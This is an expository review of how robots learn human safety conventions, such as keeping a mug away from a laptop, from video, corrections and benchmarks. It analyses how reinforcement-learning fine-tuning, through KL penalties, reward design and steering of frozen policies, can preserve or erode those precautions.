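The walkers' paths were points on a grid. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Keypoint Constraints from Visual Demonstrations for Safe Motion Planning*, infer constraints from video taken with a camera that also measures depth. Their software tracks a few points on each object, such as the top and bottom of a mug, and assumes that the person moves these points as little as the task allows. Leaving out the terms for the arm's mechanics, it looks for constraints that satisfy

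∇*J* + λ∇*g* = 0 and λ*g* = 0

where *J* measures how much the points move and *g* is zero when the path is right at the edge of what the constraint allows. The number λ measures how hard the constraint pushes the path off its cheapest course. The second equation allows a push only where the path touches the limit. A mug that curves round an obstacle must therefore be touching some limit on the curve, and the closest it comes to the obstacle gives the size of the margin.

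In simulation, a robot arm had to carry a cup past an obstacle without tilting it more than 30 degrees. The researchers compared their method with three others, in 1,000 trials each.

| What the robot takes from the demonstrations | Reached the goal | Avoided the obstacle | Kept the demonstrated limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Movements | 100% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Nothing directly; a vision-language model proposes constraints | 100% | 97.7% | 64.9% |
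| A reward, with no firm constraints | 100% | 2.1% | 0.3% |

All four methods delivered the cup every time, so a benchmark that scored only delivery would have rated them equal. The last column favours the researchers' method because it scores every method against the limits that this one inferred, but the gap between the last two columns is still informative. In a simpler task with a small car, the robot that copied movements avoided the obstacle in 99.7% of trials but kept the demonstrated distance in only 18.4%, so it had not reliably learned to leave room.

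Qiu and colleagues then used videos of people. In one, someone lifted a mug, poured from it and set it down on the other side of a container. The software worked out when each stage began and ended, how upright the mug had to stay before and after pouring, and how close to the container it had to be while pouring. A second video showed someone moving a hammer round an obstacle, turning it and putting it on a shelf. A real robot arm then did each task five times from varied starting positions and met the constraints every time. This is encouraging, but a method that worked only 55% of the time would still succeed in all five attempts at a task about one time in twenty.

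This is some of the clearest evidence that a robot can come to match a precaution that a person showed on video, without anyone demonstrating the task on a robot. But the robot learned something narrower than a convention. The researchers had specified that the constraints to consider were distances and angles, so the software had to learn how far the mug could tilt, but not that tilting might matter. It also learned to stay clear of a particular object. If it had watched someone carry coffee past a laptop, it would have learned how far to stay from the laptop, but nothing it could apply to a phone. The robot from the University of Washington slides could generalise to other electronics because engineers had told it which objects were electronic.

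The tracking also has to be accurate. When the researchers added random errors of about 5 centimetres to the tracked points in the car task, the inferred margin was off by about 7 centimetres. Ordinary video has no depth measurements, so larger errors are likely.

These methods also discard a cue that three-year-olds use, which is whether an adult seems to be following an established routine. A person's manner might help distinguish a careful detour from an absent-minded one, but it is lost when the data track only squares on a floor or points on a mug.

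### Do vision-language models know what people ought to do?

A robot can learn safety conventions from sources other than recorded movements. The text used to train a VLA's underlying model might already enable the robot to recognise a safety breach that it has never seen on video.

*EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,853 questions about 1,077 first-person video clips. Each question lists five actions the camera wearer could take next, and the model has to choose the most appropriate one and the best justification for it. Many questions involve conflicting norms, such as helping a hiking partner who is stuck in mud and keeping a safe distance. The best answer in that case is to reach dry ground first.

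The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, got both parts right on 53.7% of questions, compared with 92.4% for people. Without the video, the model scored 22.1%, slightly below the score for always giving the same answer, so it was using the clips. Rezaei and colleagues reviewed the models' reasoning on 100 questions and attributed more than 70% of the errors to poor judgement about norms and less than a quarter to misperceiving the scene. The models did comparatively well on safety.

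These were models from the first half of 2025, and newer ones are much more capable, so the gap of nearly 40 points is out of date. All the annotators were from the United States, so the human score measures agreement with what Americans consider appropriate.

*EgoGapBench* (2026) reports a later pilot on the same benchmark that is more relevant to learning from video. It used 543 of the questions and added an extra answer to each. When the extra answer was an action from a different video, models chose it about 10% of the time. When it was an action visible in the clip, one model chose it 35% of the time and another 52%, and the second model's accuracy fell from 63% to 32%. The models evidently favored what someone on screen was doing, even though the questions were about what the camera wearer should do. A robot with the same tendency might copy a chef reaching into an oven when its own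 job was to keep a child away.

When Rezaei and colleagues let GPT-4o consult the five most similar cases in their collection, its score on new questions rose from 39.8% to 49.2%, while random cases raised it only to 41.3%. On 11 questions about video from a robot assistant, GPT-4o got one or two right without the cases (the paper gives both figures) and five with them, while people got eight. Eleven questions are too few to establish much, but the result suggests that norms from human video can help a model judge scenes from a robot's point of view.

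A more basic weakness of multiple-choice questions is that they show the model it is being asked about norms. *NoRA* (2026) argues that the format reveals too little about how a model connects what it sees to reasons and actions. *NormAct* (2026) instead gives an agent an ordinary goal in a scene where an unstated norm applies, and checks whether the agent's plan follows the norm. This is closer to what a household robot faces, since someone may ask it for coffee at the far end of the table without telling it to keep the cup away from the laptop.

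A robot's arm may not carry out even a good plan. For example, Kareer and colleagues' robot sometimes put the necklace in the wrong place. A VLA could likewise answer every question about laptops correctly while its low-level policy moves the mug directly over one. Testing whether the underlying model knows a norm therefore can't replace testing what the robot does.

### A robot that learned by being corrected

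Little of a norm may be visible to an observer. For example, a person who throws away an empty can and leaves a colleague's photograph is following a rule about ownership, but an observer can't tell who owns either object by looking at it.

Tan, Brawer and Scassellati (2019), in *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots*, built a robot that learned ownership rules from what people told it. They point out that a reprimand contains a lot of information. If a robot reaches for a mug and someone says "Don't, that's Casey's!", it can learn that the mug is Casey's, that it shouldn't pick up this mug, and that Casey's ownership is the reason. It couldn't learn any of this from silent video of someone leaving the mug alone.

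The robot stores its rules in a readable form, such as "forbid trash if owned by anyone". When it learns that an action on some object is forbidden, it looks for a rule that covers this case but few cases it has learned are allowed. When it learns that an action is allowed, it narrows any rule that forbids it. It can also use its rules to infer who owns what. If it has learned not to throw away owned objects, and someone stops it throwing away a block, it infers that the block probably belongs to somebody.

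In simulation, the robot had to discover three rules about handling 20 coloured blocks, of which three people owned five each. One rule forbade putting anyone's blocks in the bin, one forbade picking up a particular person's blocks, and one applied to red blocks regardless of owner. When the robot knew who owned each block and was given permissions for half of the blocks, the rules it learned were correct in 94.5% of cases. With permissions for a quarter of the blocks, they were correct in 78.7%. Assuming that everything is allowed would have been correct in 58.3%. When the robot was unsure who owned what, its accuracy with permissions for half of the blocks fell to 84.2%.

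The robot also learned from corrections during a task. When told to throw away all 20 blocks except where a rule forbade it, the robot made 6.3 mistakes on average. It would have made 15 if it had treated everything as allowed. It started with no rules and no information about the owners, so it had to make some mistakes to learn anything.

Watching people did help the robot guess who owned each block. It used the block's position and colour and when each person had last handled it. After learning the true owners of half the blocks, it was about 90% accurate on the rest. Tan and colleagues had made ownership easier to guess by designing the simulation so that each person's blocks lay close together and owners handled their own blocks often.

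On a real Baxter robot, the system refused when a second person asked it to throw away an object that belonged to the first. It was applying a rule to a new request, which goes beyond copying what someone did. But when the second person claimed the object was exclusively theirs, the robot accepted the claim and threw it away. Its rules also covered only its own actions, so unlike the three-year-olds who corrected a puppet, it could not object when someone else broke a rule. Tan and colleagues left for future work the problem of learning norms from how people treat objects and each other.

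### What careful people leave out, and what careless people put in

Ordinary video contains few reprimands, partly because it contains few breaches. Malle and colleagues give a further reason why prohibitions are harder to learn than prescriptions. A camera can record people doing what a prescription requires, but a prohibition only rules out actions, and the number of things people aren't doing is unlimited.

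Their experiments suggest that prohibitions are also less distinct in people's minds. They showed 80 people pictures of places such as a library or a beach and asked what people are supposed to do there, or are not allowed to do. Participants listed fewer prohibitions than prescriptions and agreed less about them. Of the most common prescriptions, 87.5% were specific to one of the eight places, compared with 46% of the most common prohibitions. In a second study, with 100 people, over 90% recognised a prescription that belonged to the place in the picture, and only about half accepted one from a different place. The two figures were much closer for prohibitions.

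Because places share some safety conventions, a prohibition that a robot learned in one room could also apply in another. The robot must first learn the prohibition, and video of an accident would help because it connects an action to its result. If a recording showed coffee spilling into a keyboard, a model that predicts what happens next could learn why people carry cups around keyboards rather than over them. But engineers who filter out failed demonstrations would remove that recording.

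The opposite problem is that people on film have bad habits. Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a rule only if no demonstration breaks it. Suppose that seven out of ten people carry their coffee round the laptop and three carry it over. Those three rule out a strict prohibition, although all ten together are strong evidence of a looser one. With the earlier path lengths, the ten choices are about 7,200 times more probable if people go round four times in five out of custom than if they simply prefer short paths.

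A robot that allowed for exceptions would then have to decide whether the three people who carried mugs over keyboards were careless or had empty mugs. It would be needlessly cautious with empty mugs if it treated all three as careless, but it would learn that coffee may sometimes pass over keyboards if it treated them all as legitimate exceptions. Liu and colleagues' survey describes methods that sort recordings by demonstrator and infer separate constraints for each. These methods could identify a consistently careless person, but they wouldn't show which group the robot should copy.

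One approach is to treat everything outside the demonstrated behaviour as unsafe. The survey attributes this approach to Lindner and colleagues and notes that it removes the need to know what the demonstrators wanted. However, the robot may do badly at any task for which the demonstrations provide no good combination of behaviours. The approach also doesn't remove the demonstrators' bad habits, because those are in the demonstrations.

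### Safe for a hand, unsafe for a gripper

The safety margins a careful person keeps are suited to that person's own body. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this for constraint inference, in which software infers safety rules from demonstrations. A driver who wants to avoid hitting trees in a forest must also avoid every combination of position and speed from which hitting a tree is inevitable. A driver whose rule is to avoid only the trees therefore behaves identically to one whose rule is to avoid all of those situations, so recordings can't show which rule the driver had in mind. Under idealised conditions, the software recovers the larger set of situations, which depends on how well the demonstrator's car steers and brakes.

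Walking past a child is an example. The distance needed to stop from speed *v* while slowing at a rate *a* is *v*²/2*a*. At 1 metre per second, a person who can brake at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres, while a heavy robot that can brake at only 0.5 needs a full metre. The robot would learn from video of people that walking towards a child at this speed is still acceptable from 40 centimetres away, even though it could no longer stop in time.

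*SafeMimic* (Bahety, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) measured how often human movements are unsafe for a robot. A two-armed robot on wheels watched one video of a person doing a task with several steps, such as putting food in an oven or a pot in a sink. The system divided the video into steps, worked out what each was meant to change, and turned the person's movements into movements for the robot. The robot attempted each of seven tasks five times.

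When the robot performed the converted movements unchanged, it completed none of the tasks, and a human monitor judged 13.4% of its actions unsafe. It commonly hit things or pushed too hard, although the people in the videos had done nothing dangerous.

SafeMimic checks each movement before the robot makes it. Neural networks, trained in simulation on random and deliberately imperfect actions, predict the chances of several kinds of failure, such as a collision or a lost grip. The system rates each action's danger by the highest of these predictions. It generates variations on the person's movement, picks the least dangerous, and reverses its last step if every option looks too risky. If it runs out of safe movements, it goes back and grips the object differently.

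With these checks, 0.6% of the robot's actions were unsafe, compared with 14.2% when it explored variations without them. It succeeded at least 40% of the time on every task and 100% of the time on some. A robot that checked the person's movements but couldn't try alternatives failed.

In six of the seven tasks, the robot succeeded only after changing its grip. If it had held a saucepan as the person did, its arm would have hit the edge of the sink, so it had to grip the pan from above. In the shelf task, three people demonstrated in their own ways but all gripped the object from above, and each time the robot had to find another grip. Handing someone a knife may need the same kind of adjustment, because a person can hold a blade lightly between finger and thumb, while a gripper might squeeze it until it slips.

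SafeMimic's safety came from the simulator and from a list of failures that the researchers drew up in advance: collisions of the arm or base, joints reaching their limits, excessive force, losing a grip and dropping things. Bahety and colleagues acknowledge that the list is limited. It would protect the mug, the table and the robot's joints, but it would not protect the laptop from a spill. The robot might still carry the mug round the laptop, because its variations start from a path that went round. But if one variation crossed the keyboard with plenty of clearance and a firm grip, the check would not reject it.

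## Does reinforcement learning on the robot preserve or erode those conventions?

A robot that has learned from video to carry coffee round a laptop may then practise the delivery by itself thousands of times. Whether it still takes the detour after this RL fine-tuning depends largely on what it is rewarded for.

### How much reward does it take to undo a habit?

Engineers often add a KL penalty to the training objective, which charges the policy for moving away from the base policy, the one the robot had before practice began. Training then searches for the policy π that maximises

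E[*r*] − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where *r* is the reward, π₀ is the base policy and β sets the price of change. The KL term is the average of log(π/π₀) over the actions that the new policy takes. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy does more of what the base policy seldom did.

The policy that maximises this objective has a simple form. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, a study from Physical Intelligence, give it as a well-known result:

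π(*a*) ∝ π₀(*a*) exp(*r*(*a*)/β)

The new probability of an action is its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. (Amin and colleagues use the action's advantage, meaning how much better it turns out than the policy's usual result. For a single choice this makes no difference, because subtracting the same number from every reward leaves the proportions unchanged.)

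Suppose the base policy takes the careful route round the laptop in 95% of attempts and the shortcut over it in 5%, and the shortcut earns an extra reward *D*. After training, the odds of the shortcut are

(5/95) × exp(*D*/β)

The table shows the resulting share of shortcuts, including for a robot whose base policy takes the shortcut less often, once in a thousand attempts.

| *D*/β | Shortcut's share, starting from 5% | Shortcut's share, starting from 0.1% |
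|---|---|---|
| −3 (the reward favours the detour) | 0.3% | 0.005% |
| 0 (the reward is indifferent) | 5% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 51% | 2% |
| 5 | 89% | 13% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 96% |

Reinforcement learning preserves a convention when following it doesn't affect the reward, and erodes it when following it makes the robot slower or less likely to succeed. If following the convention increases the reward, practice strengthens it.

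A stronger initial habit helps less than one might expect. The careful robot is initially fifty times less likely than the other robot to take the shortcut, but a bonus of 6.9β is enough to make it do so half the time, compared with 2.9β for the other robot. The convention erodes more easily when the demonstrators are careless. If people in the videos carry coffee over the laptop three times in ten, and the base policy does the same, a bonus of 3β raises the robot's rate to 90%.

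The penalty is also limited to β ln 20, or about 3β, even if the first robot gives up the detour altogether and however dangerous the shortcut is. Its size depends only on how rare the new behaviour was under the base policy. The penalty is the same for reaching over a laptop as for picking up the mug with the other hand, if the base policy did both equally rarely.

Training in rounds can weaken the penalty further. If engineers use the latest policy as the new base in each round, a bonus of β per round raises the shortcut's probability from 5% to 13% after one round, 51% after three and 89% after five. Amin and colleagues' reference policy mixes human behaviour with earlier versions of the robot's policy, so each round moves it only part of the way towards the robot's latest policy.

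### What do the rewards pay for?

*D* is a side effect of the reward, which engineers usually write to make the robot finish the task or finish it quickly.

In Amin and colleagues' method, RECAP, a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. The robot loses one point for every step before the end, and a failure carries a large additional penalty. The robot acts 50 times a second, so a detour around the laptop that takes two extra seconds loses 100 points. Suppose that the penalty for failure is 10,000 points, as much as 200 seconds of work. The shortcut over the laptop then scores better on average unless it raises the chance of failure by more than one percentage point. If coffee spills on one shortcut in a thousand, the expected penalty for spills is only 10 points, and the shortcut scores 90 points better on average. This assumes that the labeller counts a wet laptop as a failure.

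In 600 practice attempts, the robot would take the shortcut about 30 times, and there is a 97% chance that it would do so without a spill. In that case, it would have experienced 30 quick deliveries and no sign of danger.

Even a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure favors faster routes if the training method discounts later rewards. *SA-VLA* (Pan, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a discount of 0.99 per step. If the direct route took 40 steps and the detour 60, the discounted reward for success would be 0.67 by the direct route and 0.55 by the detour.

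Pan and colleagues also reward the robot for progress. While it is carrying an object, each step gets a reward proportional to how much closer the object has come to its destination. Over a whole delivery, the total is proportional to the distance between start and finish, so without discounting, a detour usually gets as much reward as a straight line. With discounting, the straight line gets slightly more because the rewards come sooner.

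### Do robots change how they do a task?

*SimpleVLA-RL* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear case in which a robot kept the demonstrated outcome but dropped the demonstrated movement. Li and colleagues trained a VLA to imitate 1,000 recordings of each task on a simulated two-armed robot. One task was to put a can next to a pot, and in every recording the robot grasped the can, carried it over and set it down. The VLA then practised in simulation, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. It learned to push the can across the table instead, and its success rate on the task rose from 28.1% to 61.2%. It also learned to push in a task that involved placing one object beside another. Li and colleagues call this behaviour "pushcut", short for a push-driven shortcut.

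They point out that pushing and grasping earn the same reward once the can arrives. This left the policy free to change but doesn't explain why pushing took over. The most likely reason is that pushing was more reliable. The cloned policy failed in nearly three-quarters of its attempts, and if a push fails less often than a grasp, it earns more reward on average. Their account doesn't give separate success rates for the two methods, so this is a guess.

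Two of their training choices made such a change easier. They removed the KL penalty, partly to save memory and partly because it might discourage new behaviour. Without the penalty, a behaviour with even a small advantage can eventually dominate. They also raised the sampling temperature from 1 to 1.6, which makes unlikely actions more common during practice. If a single choice decided which way the mug went, this would raise the shortcut's share of practice attempts from 5% to 14%. For the more careful robot, the share would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%, giving training many more shortcuts to reward.

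Still, RL can only reinforce behavior that the robot already produces at least occasionally. On five tasks, policies that had seen no demonstrations never succeeded, either before or after RL. This fits the formula, since a probability of zero multiplied by any factor remains zero. With 100 demonstrations per task, RL raised average success from 7.3% to 25.4%. No recording showed the robot pushing a can, but a clumsy attempt to grasp one can easily push it, and RL could then reinforce the push. A robot could discover the route over the laptop in the same way, even if everyone on film went around it.

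Pushing a can is harmless, and the recordings came from a simulated robot, so pushcut does not show a robot losing a human safety convention. The same change would matter more with other objects. If the success test checks only where a mug ends up, a robot that slides a full mug across the table passes even if coffee spills.

#### Laundry and espresso

RECAP provides evidence from real robots. The robot first learns a task from demonstrations, then attempts it repeatedly, sometimes with an expert taking over to correct a mistake. A value model learns to predict how many steps remain until success. The system uses these predictions to label each recorded action "positive" if it was better than expected and "negative" if it was worse. The policy then trains on all the recordings, with the label as an extra input. When deployed, the robot always receives the "positive" label, which prompts it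 to produce the better kind of action.

Practice more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) on two of the hardest tasks, folding varied laundry and making espresso, and roughly halved the failures. For T-shirts and shorts, Amin and colleagues used only the robot's own attempts, without corrections. Two rounds of practice raised throughput by 50%. The success rate had already passed 90% after one round, so the second mainly made the robot faster.

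Throughput may have risen because the robot fumbled less, moved its arms faster or left out something that the demonstrators did, and the measure doesn't distinguish between these. Fumbling less is a pure gain, but faster arms could break a safety convention even along the same path, because people usually slow down when they carry something hot past someone.

*VLA-RL* (2025) also found that attempts became shorter as RL training succeeded, and attributes this to more efficient sequences of actions. But if an attempt stops as soon as it succeeds, a policy that fails less often will have shorter attempts on average even if its actions are no more efficient, because fewer attempts run to the time limit.

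RL can also teach a custom. In one RECAP experiment, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. Each attempt began with the shirt in a position from which the earlier policy often folded it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Which way a collar faces is purely a matter of custom, and the robot learned it because people graded it. The espresso task counted spilt coffee as a failure, so training favoured careful pouring. Grading would be much less effective at teaching precautions against accidents too rare to occur during practice.

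### Does RL stay close to what the robot already did?

RL often changes a model less than supervised fine-tuning does, although pushcut might suggest that RL freely rewrites a policy. Supervised fine-tuning trains on fixed examples, as behaviour cloning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on three language tasks and on a simulated robot learning to pick up a can. At the same level of success on the new task, models trained with RL kept more of their earlier abilities.

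Models forgot more the further they moved from the base model, as measured by KL divergence on the new task. This distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71% in language models. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute RL's advantage to its training data, which comes from the model's own attempts. RL therefore mostly adjusts the likelihood of things the model already does, whereas supervised examples can pull the model towards behaviour it would hardly ever have produced.

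They also proved that, in a simplified setting where the reward is 1 or 0, policy gradient (a standard RL method) converges to the always-successful policy closest to the base policy, even without a KL penalty. If both routes always deliver the mug, the base policy already always succeeds, so the theorem predicts that the robot will keep going round the laptop 95% of the time.

The theorem assumes that a given course of action either always succeeds or always fails, which is seldom true of a robot. Suppose the careful route works 60% of the time and the shortcut 90%, and the robot can't get better at either. If each round of training keeps only the successful attempts and teaches the robot to copy them, it multiplies the odds that the robot takes the shortcut by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5. A robot that starts out taking the shortcut 5% of the time would take it 7% of the time after one round and 75%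 after ten.

This pressure disappears if the robot can learn to make the detour reliably. Reinforcement learning is therefore more likely to erode a precaution that the robot performs clumsily than one it performs well, even if both are equally common in its training videos. This may have happened to grasping in the can task. The detour is similarly at risk because a longer path gives an unsteady arm more chances to drop the mug.

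A reward for speed changes the prediction, because only the fastest deliveries then earn the maximum. The successful policy closest to the base policy may therefore not maximise the reward.

### Do robots forget what they don't practise?

RL on one task could also damage conventions that matter in other tasks. The evidence is mixed, and whether this happens depends heavily on how engineers set up the training.

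The most reassuring results come from Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*. They trained VLAs with RL on a series of simulated tasks, one after another, without letting them return to earlier ones. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the model's original weights *W*₀ and learns only a small addition:

*W* = *W*₀ + *BA*

*B* and *A* are thin matrices with far fewer parameters than *W*₀. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the added matrices had about 100 million.

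Across several benchmarks, the models lost less than two percentage points on average on tasks they had practised earlier, and they usually improved on tasks they had never practised. To find out why, Hu and colleagues removed one component at a time on a benchmark about object positions.

| Version | Average success at the end | Points lost on earlier tasks | Success on tasks never practised |
|---|---|---|---|
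| Large VLA, RL and LoRA | 81.2% | 0.3 | 57.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning instead of RL | 29.9% | 78.7 | 1.1% |
| Small network instead of the large VLA | 13.1% | 11.4 | 0.0% |
| No LoRA | 7.3% | 40.9 | 0.0% |

The small network's loss on earlier tasks is measured from its success rate just after practising each one. The loss looks modest only because that rate was already low. Before the series began, the network had succeeded about 67% of the time.

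The last row qualifies Shenfeld and colleagues' argument. Learning from its own attempts did not protect the model from forgetting when training could change all of its weights. Low forgetting in this study therefore depended on the whole training recipe, and an engineer who uses RL without the adapter can't count on it.

#### Losing skills while still practising them

A robot can lose the ability to do a task even while it keeps practising it. In *Uncertainty-Gated Exploration Noise Suppresses Task Collapse in Online RL Fine-Tuning*, Yardımcı and Çoğurcu (2026) trained the small model SmolVLA on seven simulated tasks at once. Policies of this kind need added noise to try out new movements, and they compared three ways of setting the amount. They counted a task as collapsed if its success rate over the last five evaluations was below half its rate before RL.

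With a fixed amount of noise, four tasks collapsed in one run, one in another and none in the third. When a network learned how much noise to add, four, six and five tasks collapsed in the three runs. When a controller adjusted the noise according to how familiar the scene was and how well the robot seemed to be doing, no task collapsed in any run. Average success with the controller still fell from about 65% to between 56% and 59%, and none of the methods improved the robot with this amount of training.

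Yardımcı and Çoğurcu note that a task whose success rate has fallen to zero is especially hard to recover. The robot never receives the reward for it, so nothing reinforces the behaviour. A precaution is even less protected, because a reward for delivery is no higher when the robot takes the detour. If noisy updates erode the detour, the reward gives the robot no incentive to restore it.

How much a robot retains can depend on the number format. The researchers followed a standard recipe that stores the policy's parameters at such low precision that rounding erases many small updates. In the part of the model that produces actions, 96% of the parameters did not change over three consecutive rounds of training. When the researchers kept a more precise copy of the parameters, performance collapsed on three tasks even with the controller, and on all seven with fixed noise. They ran each setup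 only once and didn't search for a learning rate that suited the new format, so a lower rate might have prevented the collapses.

Pan and colleagues report a subtler loss. They tested π0.5 in simulation with unfamiliar camera angles and starting positions. It succeeded in 81% of trials without RL, while a version trained by RL for success alone succeeded in 77.5%. They caution that the two aren't directly comparable, and the gap is small enough to be chance. But the RL version also had an extra module for spatial information, and a model with that module and no RL scored 83.25%, so RL may have lowered the success rate by nearly six percentage points. With the progress reward and a different way of exploring, the RL-trained model reached 83.75%, about the same as without RL.

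They argue that RL with sparse rewards weakens a model's grasp of spatial layout and encourages it to rely on visual cues that work only from familiar viewpoints. If so, a robot could lose a precaution even when training doesn't reward skipping it. To keep a mug 20 centimetres from a laptop, a robot must judge where both are. If it gets worse at this, it may pass too close while still trying to go round the laptop.

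### Why success rates can miss a lost precaution

All these studies measure forgetting as a fall in success. Shenfeld and colleagues, for instance, taught a robot to pick up a can, then tested whether it could still open and close drawers. That test would not have shown whether the robot had also begun to swing the can over a laptop.

Studies of forgetting also tend to look for damage on tasks the robot no longer practises, but a convention would tend to erode on the task it is practising, where the pressure to drop a detour is strongest. Success on that task would stay level or rise. If a robot went from taking shortcuts 5% of the time to 89%, and dropped the mug less often as a result, its benchmark score would improve.

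SimpleVLA-RL shows that reinforcement learning (RL) can preserve what a robot can do, as measured by success rate, while changing how the robot does it. Li and colleagues trained policies on nine tasks and measured success on a tenth. Supervised fine-tuning often reduced success on the tenth task to zero, while RL improved it in every case they tested, in one from 43.3% to 71.8%. In another set of simulated tasks, however, RL replaced grasping with pushing.

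Some rewards do depend on how the robot acts. In *Towards Long-Lived Robots*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) reward a VLA partly for matching reference trajectories, which would favour a detour if the reference includes one. They report a 22% gain in average success over supervised fine-tuning when the model learns tasks in sequence, but that figure, too, measures whether the robot finished its tasks, not how it moved.

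KL divergence is more informative than success, because any change of route adds to it. If the divergence is small in scenes with a laptop, the robot can't have changed its route there often. But researchers usually average the divergence over all scenes. If the robot goes from taking the shortcut 5% of the time to 89%, that adds about 2 to the divergence in a scene with a laptop. If only one training scene in a hundred contains a laptop, the average rises by about 0.02, which would be easy to miss among the harmless changes from practice.

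None of these studies tracks what happens during RL to a convention that a robot learned from people. A simple test would count how often the mug passes over the laptop before and after practice, then repeat the count with a cushion in the laptop's place. The reward should vary between runs. With an undiscounted reward for success, the detour should survive as long as both routes are equally reliable, but a penalty for every step should make it rarer. Some tests should use scenes in which the robot never practised, since it might drop the detour only on the table where it had learned that the shortcut was quicker.

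## How can a robot improve by trial and error and keep the conventions?

The least disruptive way to let a robot practise is to keep its trained policy fixed and train a small addition to it. If the policy takes the robot round the laptop, practice then has less scope to change that behaviour. Engineers have built several versions of this method, which differ in how far the robot can depart from the original policy.

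### Steering or correcting a frozen policy

Many robot policies start from random numbers and turn them into an action over several steps. Engineers can set up these steps so that the same numbers always give the same action in the same scene. Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues (2025) use this in *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* to improve a robot's actions without changing its policy. Their method, DSRL, trains a small second network to choose the numbers that would otherwise be random.

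A policy cloned from ten demonstrations put a cube in a bowl in 2 of 10 attempts on a real robot arm. After about 40 practice episodes with DSRL, it succeeded in 9 of 10. With the much larger model π0, DSRL raised success at switching on a toaster from 5 in 20 to 18 in 20.

The frozen policy still produces every action, so the robot should only do the kinds of things its demonstrators did, but DSRL can change how often it does them. Suppose a single random number decides the mug's route, and the robot goes over the laptop whenever the number exceeds 1.645, which happens 5% of the time. If the second network always outputs 2, every mug goes over the laptop. Capping the number at 3 would prevent this in a robot that normally takes the shortcut once in a thousand attempts, because that robot takes it only when the number exceeds 3.09. Real policies use many random numbers, so the cutoff is less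 clear, but steering should preserve a precaution best when the demonstrators almost never skipped it.

Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, correct the policy's output instead. Their method, RLT, gives a small network the VLA's proposed movement *ã* for the next fifth of a second. The network outputs a revised movement *a*, and training minimises

−*Q*(*a*) + β‖*a* − *ã*‖²

where *Q* estimates the reward to come and β sets the price of leaving the proposal. Within hours, RLT made robots up to three times as fast at the hardest part of jobs such as plugging in an Ethernet cable. Half of its practised insertions were faster than every insertion by the people who had teleoperated the demonstrations. When the connector caught, the robot pressed and wiggled it, which no demonstration had shown. So a penalty for leaving the proposal doesn't rule out new techniques.

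This penalty depends on distance, whereas a KL penalty depends on how rarely the base policy did something. Moving the mug 30 centimetres off its proposed path is penalised 225 times as heavily as moving it 2 centimetres, which discourages jumping to another route but hardly discourages cutting a corner. The VLA also makes each new proposal from the arm's current position, so small departures can add up unless the VLA steers back.

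RLT has another safeguard, though Xu and colleagues chose it for efficiency. The robot practises only the hardest 5 to 20 seconds of a task that lasts 30 to 120 seconds, and the frozen VLA controls the rest. If the robot had to carry a charger round a laptop before plugging it in, practising the plugging in would not change the route.

#### Using people's corrections

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, also keep the VLA frozen, but they use human corrections to decide which departures matter. When a person takes over, the system records what the VLA had proposed and what the person did instead. A model learns to predict the correction and how much it varies in each direction of movement. Training then tries to keep

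(1/*n*) Σ (*a*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ)² / σᵢ²

below a fixed limit, where *h*ᵢ is the predicted human action in direction *i*, σᵢ is its predicted spread and *n* is the number of directions. If people's corrections to a mug's height vary by 1 centimetre and their sideways corrections by 3, an error of 3 centimetres in height counts nine times as much as the same error sideways.

With the same amount of robot data, BEE succeeded in 91.2% of trials across four tasks, compared with 57.5% for RLT, 42.1% for DSRL and 38.8% for the policy before practice. DSRL was at a disadvantage because it cannot use corrections. RLT caught up on one task, charging a phone, when it had about three times as much data.

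Consistent corrections give a clue to what people care about that silent video doesn't. However, Zhao and colleagues note that the predicted spread is less reliable where corrections are sparse. People don't correct a precaution that the VLA already takes, so BEE would learn little about the detour until practice had begun to erode it and somebody intervened.

#### The case for changing the policy

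Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) object in *EXPO-FT* that steering confines a robot to behaviour its policy already has. Their system keeps training the whole VLA, makes small edits to the actions it proposes, and picks the original or edited action with the highest estimated value. It succeeded in 30 of 30 trials on each of eight tasks, after an average of 19 minutes of robot data. On the four tasks where they also tried the steering method DSRL, it averaged 19 successes in 30 trials, about the same as the policy before practice.

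People corrected the robot during EXPO-FT's practice, so the steering limit may not explain the whole gap. A later version from the same researchers, described in *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), used no corrections, though it was tested on different tasks. It raised average success from 42% to 97% on four fast-moving tasks, such as balancing a ball, with at most ten minutes of robot data.

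EXPO-FT caps the size of each edit to the VLA's actions, but edits can add up, so the cap protects the conventions less than it seems to. The VLA trains on what the robot did during practice, including the edited actions. Once it has learned to make an edited movement itself, the next edit starts from that movement.

### Practising while still training on demonstrations

Engineers who change the whole policy can keep showing it the original demonstrations. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, did this with robots that practised in simulation and then worked on a real table. Their training minimises

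*L*(RL) + β*L*(demonstrations)

The first term falls as the robot earns more reward in simulation, and the second is an ordinary imitation loss on 20 to 50 real demonstrations of each task. Training with both terms raised average real-world success from 40.0% to 64.0% for OpenVLA and from 45.9% to 66.1% for π0.5, compared with imitation alone on real and simulated demonstrations. These figures come from one trained copy of each model per task.

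When Shi and colleagues left real demonstrations out of RL, π0.5 did much worse at picking up and placing objects. When they also left them out of the earlier stage, it succeeded 6.3% of the time, compared with 81.3% for the full method.

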